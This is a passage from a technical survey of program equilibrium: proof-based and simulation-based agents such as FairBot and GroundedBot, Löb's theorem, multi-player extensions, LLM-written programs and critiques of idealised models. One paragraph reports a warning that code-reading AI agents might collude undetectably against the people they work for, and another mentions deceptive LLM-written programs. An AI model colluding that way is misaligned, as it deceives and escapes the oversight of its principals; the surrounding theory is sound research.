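If ε is 0.01, for example, the average is 100. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one that simulated it copies this move, and so on back to the first. The programs therefore always cooperate, and chance affects only how long this takes. A time limit that allowed fewer than 1,000 simulations would cut off about 0.004% of runs.

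A defector gains very little. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that an opponent defects with probability *q*. It defects with the same probability when GroundedBot simulates it, so GroundedBot defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. Each defection earns the opponent 1 extra point, and each time GroundedBot defects the opponent loses 2. Compared with mutual cooperation, its average gain is

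*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q*,

which is positive only if ε is more than 1/2. For any smaller ε, two GroundedBots are in equilibrium.

GroundedBot can still be exploited in Barasz and colleagues' sense, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. With ε at 0.01, it averages 0.99 points against DefectBot's 1.02. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes matches between GroundedBots proportionally longer.

Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each level of simulation takes the place of a round. He extends the method to other two-player games, turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for the single game.

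Unlike a modal agent, GroundedBot copies its opponent's action directly, and its random exit determines the outcome. The deepest level of simulation corresponds to world 0 in the chain of worlds. Two GroundedBots cooperate at that level, and each level above copies the one below.

The random exit also gives a consistent outcome to matches that would otherwise have none. If an opponent simulates GroundedBot and does the opposite, GroundedBot's probability of cooperating, *p*, satisfies *p* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than one half.

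### Matches between provers and simulators

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and GroundedBot cooperate with each other, even though they reach cooperation in such different ways. Let A be the sentence "GroundedBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers are".

1. PA proves that if □A, then FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's definition.
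2. PA proves that if FairBot cooperates, then A, because GroundedBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

FairBot finds a proof of A and cooperates. Its side of the match still relies on Löb's theorem, and simulation only makes line 2 easy to prove. Oesterheld works with the unlimited FairBot, but line 3 has the form that Critch's theorem requires, so the result should also hold for DupocBot(*k*) when *k* is large. GroundedBot would then usually have to run DupocBot's proof search to learn DupocBot's move, so the match would be as slow as the search.

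CIMCIC cooperates with GroundedBot, and proving this doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. For GroundedBot, this implication follows from the program's text, as in line 2.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedBot. GroundedBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot cannot prove that GroundedBot defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against GroundedBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with GroundedBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. PA can prove that GroundedBot meets this condition without the extra axiom of PA+1, because simulating DefectBot is a short computation that ends. A limited PrudentBot could therefore check GroundedBot without proving that a long search fails,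 which was the obstacle with DupocBot.

With this change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedBot cooperate and are in equilibrium. Oesterheld requires ε to be at most 2/3. This bound differs from the 1/2 above because his payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4 if GroundedBot still cooperates, but the player gets only 1 if GroundedBot copies the defection.

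But GroundedBot doesn't always act like FairBot. CupodBot(*k*) defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. The sentence "GroundedBot defects, whatever its random numbers are" is false, so no proof of it exists. CupodBot(*k*) therefore cooperates for every *k*, and GroundedBot cooperates too. FairBot, by contrast, exploits the unlimited CupodBot.

Each pair in the table below lists the move of the agent named at the top, followed by its opponent's. An asterisk marks a defection that GroundedBot changes to cooperation with probability ε.

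| Opponent | FairBot | GroundedBot |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | C, C | C, C |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D*, D |
| PrudentBot (original) | C, C | D*, D |
| CupodBot | D, C | C, C |

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a finished simulation is a proof of what the program does. The two can still lead to different moves against CupodBot. The record of CupodBot(*k*)'s failed search is too long a proof for DupocBot(*k*) to find, but GroundedBot has no length limit and can simulate the search until it ends. If CupodBot's search has no limit either, neither the search nor GroundedBot's simulation ever ends.

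### Three or more players

GroundedBot may never halt if it has to simulate two opponents, each of which also simulates two. With ε at 0.01, each program starts almost two more on average, so the number of programs usually grows forever. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% here.

In their improved design, each program sets its simulation depth in advance by reading a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with numbers removed from the front, so that they get lower counts. It chooses its move from the results, as a player in a repeated game would respond to earlier rounds. No chain of simulations can be longer than the original count, so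 the process ends with probability 1.

A program can end with probability 1 and still take too long on average. With three players, each extra step at least triples the number of simulations but is only slightly less likely than the step before, so the average running time is infinite for small ε. Most of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results reduces the average to at most a fixed power of 1/ε, provided the programs choose their moves quickly.

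If all players read the same random list, these programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without a shared list, the programs cannot sustain some of these combinations. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
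- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

Two lawyers are enough to deter a defector, but both of the other pirates have to hire one. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on one number in its random list, and that number is the same in all the simulations another pirate runs. Each of the others then sees the defection with probability 3/4, independently, so both see it with probability 9/16. If they respond by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces, which is more than he would get by cooperating. Defecting in response doesn't deter him either, because he is first in line and still gets 14 whenever he defects.

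Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, can sustain it. Simulation-based programs do not need shared randomness in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player gets 2 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting themselves, and Cooper and colleagues show that separate random lists are enough when payoffs add up in this way.

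Critch used Payor's lemma to show that proof-based agents in larger groups don't need a tree of simulations. But Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a simulator only needs to run the network.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can play these games by writing the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading open and closed models predicted programs' behaviour and classified their strategies. They also studied the programs that models submitted in pairs and in evolving populations, and how these programs changed over repeated games. Some programs maximised their own payoff, some cooperated and some were deceptive.

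A program can fit any of these descriptions without proving anything about its opponent. Cooperation in repeated games is weak evidence of reasoning from provability, because players can reward and punish each other's earlier moves, as tit for tat does. A better test would be a single round between two differently written programs that each cooperate only if the other does, with no random exit to stop them from simulating each other forever. A language model would also have to explain why they cooperate, since the answer could come from published work on FairBot in its training data.

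A language model that reads an opponent's code and predicts its move does a job similar to FairBot's proof search. But if the model wrongly predicts cooperation, it may cooperate with a defector, and a program can be written to cause that mistake. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, though it can fail to recognise a cooperator.

Language models reasoned formally about provability in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* and in Duclaux and colleagues' project. They proved what other programs would do but were not players themselves.

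A player could combine the two roles. It would ask a language model for a proof that its opponent cooperates, have Lean's kernel check the proof, and defect if the check failed. This player would be as safe as FairBot as long as the proof system proved only true statements. But two such players might still defect against each other. The argument that two DupocBots cooperate depends on each being certain to find a short enough proof if one exists. DupocBot's exhaustive search guarantees this, but a language model might miss the proof. Running an exhaustive search whenever the model failed would restore the argument, but the player would then need as much time as DupocBot against any opponent whose cooperation it could not prove.

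## Arguments about the value of models that can be analysed but not run

No one has published a run of two proof-searching players, so the case for modal agents rests on analysis. People have used that analysis to argue that differently written programs can cooperate in a single game without either being exploitable, to predict that capable players who read each other's code will cooperate, and to claim that a programmer could build a player that works this way.

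Barasz and colleagues claim only that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. They ask whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the setup artificial, mainly because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, but also because even limited players might need intractably long computations. They think that people read each other far too poorly for the theorems to apply to them, and that governments and companies are closer to the setup, though applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward either.

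Elsewhere in the paper, Barasz and colleagues are bolder. They promise that all the theorems would hold for limited agents, a claim about design that went further than anything they had proved. They also use an example from ordinary life to explain why an agent should defect against CooperateBot. In it, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which acts as CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they take seriously the point that the world doesn't come with its agents labelled. Nobody has a formula for a virus, so the example supports a preference between agents more than a prediction about them.

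Levine calls the FairBot theorem a "proof of concept", which is again a claim about possibility. He comes closer to prediction when he calls games between programs a natural model of how AI agents will deal with each other, because programs can be more transparent to one another than people can. He also warns that such agents might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect. The theorem supports this worry as much as the hope of cooperation, since it holds whether or not anyone outside the game benefits.

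The claim that such cooperation is possible can mean that formulas with the required properties exist, or that two machines could cooperate in this way. The 2014 theorem shows the first, but no program can play FairBot against every opponent. Critch's later theorem about limited FairBots shows the second. There is still no equally general result for PrudentBot.

### Solving a problem first with unlimited computing power

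The usual defence of such models draws on the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not necessarily follow from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could complete it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after Shannon described his program.

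*Unbounded analysis* uses this history to argue that Poe lacked an understanding of what had to be computed, which is more basic than a fast computer. Someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less, and probably does not yet understand the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the 2013 workshop where the work on modal agents began, chooses research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the task were much simpler. For example, nobody knows how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after discovering that atoms have parts. MIRI does not want anyone to run the solutions it looks for. Similarly, Deep Blue did not search the whole tree of possible chess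 moves, but its designers needed the idea of that tree.

LaVictoire has defended modal agents in similar terms, arguing that mathematicians start with clean cases because they can prove things about them, then add complications one at a time. He compared this to looking under the streetlight first, and expected many of the findings to hold once researchers added randomness and limits on computation. FairBots do still cooperate when proof length is limited, although showing this required a new proof.

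The comparison with chess is weak in one respect, because Shannon's search would end on a large enough computer, while FairBot's search may never end on any computer. *Unbounded analysis* itself recommends asking for a program that needs only an impossibly large computer. DupocBot(*k*) meets this standard for every *k*, but FairBot does not. The history of chess is therefore an argument for studying DupocBot with an enormous limit on proof length. Removing the limit is a further step, which avoids counting characters in proofs.

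*Unbounded analysis* also warns that mistakes are harder to catch when nobody can run the code, and that a simplification can remove the difficulty one wanted to understand. Its example is an agent that must decide whether to build a successor. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the problem becomes trivial, but the successor then has to be smaller than the agent, which rules out the interesting cases.

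The simplified PrudentBot also leaves out the main obstacle to building a limited version, which is proving that a search fails, because PA+1 makes this easy. The recommended remedy is to state exactly what the simplification left out and require the next solution to address it. Critch and colleagues did this when they listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

### The demand for a halting oracle

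One objection comes from MIRI's own paper on tiling agents (agents that build successors like themselves), which argues that a theory of agents is too demanding if it requires a halting oracle. No known physical device works as one, and a programmer has no direct way to approximate a player that depends on one.

Some writers reply that a player with an oracle is a useful, if unrealistic, stand-in for a mind far more capable than ours. But Turing's theorem applies to every program, however capable. More computing power means a larger *k*, and larger limits do not always bring the players closer to the unlimited ones. For example, DupocBot may cooperate with a CupodBot that has a much smaller limit.

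A better reply is that many theories of ideal rationality have the same problem. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* imagines an agent that is asked whether some program halts and gets a larger reward for the correct answer. An agent that always made the better choice would be a halting oracle. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, cannot run on a computer either. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky (2015), who also co-wrote the work on modal agents, calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of agents and says it would need a high-level halting oracle to run.

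Other respected models also cannot be run, but this doesn't show that conclusions about modal agents carry over to real players. Modal agents do have one practical advantage over AIXI, since one can work out what any two of them do with a short calculation.

A reader commenting on *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI's post explaining its method, suggests that if a problem looks impossibly hard even with vast computing power, the assumptions may be wrong. The troublesome assumption for FairBot is that it defects whenever no proof of any length exists. Limiting the proof length removes this assumption.

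### Findings that may belong to the language

Another objection, suggested by LaVictoire's streetlight analogy, is that matches between modal agents may be easy to calculate because GL can express so little, not because cooperation between programs is simple. GL cannot refer to all opponents, the length of a proof or the probability of a move, all of which matter to real players.

Research on tiling shows how a formal language can create a difficulty. Early work studied logical agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion, and Löb's theorem caused serious problems for them. Stuart Armstrong noted that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Cooperation between FairBots also depends on Löb's theorem, so it too might be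 a product of the formal language.

GroundedBot is some evidence against this, because two copies of it cooperate without searching for proofs. Cooperation between programs that respond to each other's behavior is therefore not peculiar to provability logic, though the route through Löb's theorem may be. Levine points out that FairBot either finds a proof or does not, while an agent facing an unfamiliar program might need a degree of confidence in what the program will do. He suggests logical induction, a method that assigns prices to mathematical statements as if they were stocks and adjusts them as new proofs appear. No trader with bounded risk and a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices. A theorem of GL cannot settle whether players that use such prices would cooperate as FairBots do.

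Some results about modal agents also apply to opponents that the modal language cannot express. For example, no opponent definable by a formula of arithmetic can exploit FairBot.

### Imperfect exchange of source code

Barasz and colleagues put the perfectly reliable exchange of code first among the artificial features of their setup. A player could show one program and run another, and the opponent would then learn nothing about the player's move from a proof about the program shown.

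Cooperation can survive some unreliability. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that a cheat runs DefectBot but shows FairBot's listing to an opponent who plays FairBot. With probability *r*, an inspection reveals the true program before the game. The opponent then defects and the cheat gets 1. Otherwise the opponent cooperates and the cheat gets 3. On average the cheat gets

*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*,

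compared with 2 for playing FairBot honestly. Cheating pays only if *r* is below 1/2. So inspections that catch more than half of all false listings are enough to deter this cheat, provided they never accuse an honest player. But FairBot is no longer unexploitable, because it gets 0 whenever an inspection misses a cheat.

Accurate code may also be of little use to the player who reads it. Levine notes that current training methods produce AI systems whose reasoning even their own engineers often cannot follow. A player with the complete and accurate code of such a system might still be unable to prove what its next move will be. The model assumes that players' code allows short enough proofs, and most current AI systems were not designed to allow them.

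### Agents inside the world they reason about

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object to theories that place an agent outside its world. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a machine with buttons and a screen, and needs no theory of themselves. A real agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts, and may meet copies of itself. AIXI does not fit this description. It is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so it is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its surroundings.

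Modal agents do somewhat better than AIXI, because FairBot's opponent can be another FairBot, just as powerful as itself, and each has to reason about a player that reasons about it. In other respects they stand outside the world, as AIXI does. Each receives a complete description of its opponent and returns a single move, and nothing that happens can damage or alter it. FairBot also does not compare the results of its possible actions, since its designer did that when choosing the rule.

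Proof-based agents have trouble when they must make this comparison themselves. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that prefers more money and knows its own code chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. This seems safe because no such proof should exist.

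Let *p* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose *p* has a proof. The agent then finds a proof of the kind it wants and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *p* is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10 and a conditional with a false first half is true.
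3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 from the agent's code, so it proves □*p* → *p*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *p*, and the agent takes the $5.

The theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate also makes this agent choose the smaller bill, and it explains why DIMCID defects against everyone. Demski and Garrabrant add that the order in which the agent searches for proofs matters. An agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10 in this simple case, but in a world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest.

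This weakens any claim that the theory of modal agents explains how an agent should choose. FairBot avoids the problem only because its rule does not depend on what would happen if it acted differently. But the same kind of analysis revealed the five-and-ten problem without anyone having to build the agent. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as an inspiration as well as a foil, because it gives a clear account of agents that stand outside their world, and they would like an equally clear account of agents inside theirs.

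### Earlier work on computable players

Economists met many of these problems in the 1980s and 1990s. Ken Binmore, whose suggestion led Howard to let programs read each other's listings, wanted a theory of rational players that modelled how they think. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1988) examines what it takes to treat players as computing machines. As Barasz and colleagues recount, Binmore had suggested a year earlier that players could exchange their code numbers before a game. He rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, and held that a rational player must be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. PrudentBot meets this requirement against CooperateBot, but FairBot does not.

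Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proves that no Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer program) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The game of matching pennies illustrates how such a result can arise. Suppose that program T reads its opponent's code and always matches the opponent's move. We can write an opponent that runs T on the opponent's own code and plays the opposite of T's move, so T either plays the wrong move or never plays. Anderlini shows that the impossibility remains even if all the machines are economically optimising. He traces it to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational.

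*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning 1992) gives a more encouraging result. Computable players can act rationally if they play only a suitable class of solvable games against opponents who also use rational algorithms, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible in many other classes too, but no single algorithm is rational in all of them. The evaluators described earlier are also restricted to one class, since they work only against players with published formulas. Barasz and colleagues cite both Anderlini and Canning as precedents for their own failure to find an optimal agent.

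In many repeated games, every finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed memory) has a best response that is also an automaton, but finding it may take a more powerful machine. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that allowing players to be any Turing machine does not solve this problem for a large class of repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

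A game can also have a solution that nobody can play. *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (Tashiro, 1997) gives an example with two players who each want a low score. Player 1 names a number *x*, then player 2 sees it and names a number *y*. Player 2 scores *x* if *y* codes a complete record of program number *x* halting on its own code, and *x* + *y* + 1 otherwise. Player 2 should therefore name such a record if the program halts, and 0 if it does not. No program can do this for every *x*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Yet a program can check whether any given pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium, and the pair (0, 0) is one. Tashiro took the idea from Michael Rabin, who in 1957 described a game that one player can always win in theory, although nobody can give that player workable instructions.

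Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, found that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in which all players use computable strategies, but that no algorithm finds an equilibrium for every such game. The situation with modal agents is the reverse, since one method finds the outcome of every match, but there are agents that no program can play against every opponent.

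### What an analyst can calculate and the players cannot

*Undecidable Statements in Game Theory* (Ewerhart, 1997), an economics paper that used provability logic 17 years before Barasz and colleagues, shows the gap between analyst and player most clearly. Its players act only on what PA proves from their assumptions about each other. Each player ignores any opposing strategy that PA proves a rational opponent would not choose, and makes a best reply to some belief about the rest. If PA rules out every opposing strategy, the player considers all of them. Because each player's rationality is defined in terms of the other's, Ewerhart uses the diagonal lemma to state these assumptions and the fixed point theorem to turn statements about possible moves into closed formulas. A finite procedure then finds which strategies rational players might choose.

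His definitions have a surprising consequence even in a very small game. Each pair of payoffs lists Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column always does better with Left, and PA proves that a rational Column does not play Right. Row should therefore expect Left and play Up, provided that PA does not rule out Left as well. PA could rule out Left only if it were inconsistent, in which case Row would have to consider both columns and might play Down. The statement "a rational Row does not play Down" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which is true but not provable in PA.

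Anyone looking at the table can see that Row plays Up, but a third player who relied only on PA could not count on it. Ewerhart finds a similar gap in a version of the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. PA cannot settle whether a rational player might depart from the standard solution. He suggests avoiding such gaps by giving each player a private model of the opponents.

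Suppose FairBot plays U, the unlimited CupodBot, and each runs as a plain search. FairBot looks for a proof that U cooperates, and U looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Neither proof exists, so both programs run forever and neither makes a move. An analyst can still fill in three rows of a table and find that FairBot defects and U cooperates.

The analyst's advantage over the players comes from knowing both formulas and assuming that PA and the theories PA+*n* are consistent, which PA cannot prove. It does not require more computing power. We could give the players this knowledge by replacing them with evaluators, but that would change the match being analysed, because FairBot's definition would then require it to cooperate with U's evaluator, as we saw earlier.

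One could conclude that the theory is only about formulas. In the match with U, "FairBot defects" means that a certain sentence of arithmetic is false, and treating a false sentence as a defection is only one possible convention. The table gives FairBot 3 points and U 0, but under the rules of the 2013 tournament, two programs that ran out of time would each have scored 0.

This conclusion is too strong for a match between two FairBots, where two plain proof searches would both end in cooperation. The calculation describes what programs would do, and the analyst only gets the answer sooner. The same is true whenever both players cooperate because the required proofs exist.

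When an action depends on the absence of a proof, the formulas predict less reliably what programs do. The table for FairBot and U gives the right moves for DupocBot and CupodBot when their limits are equal and the proof system is suitably symmetric, but it can be wrong when DupocBot's limit is much larger. The formulas are the same in both cases because GL cannot express a player's search limit.
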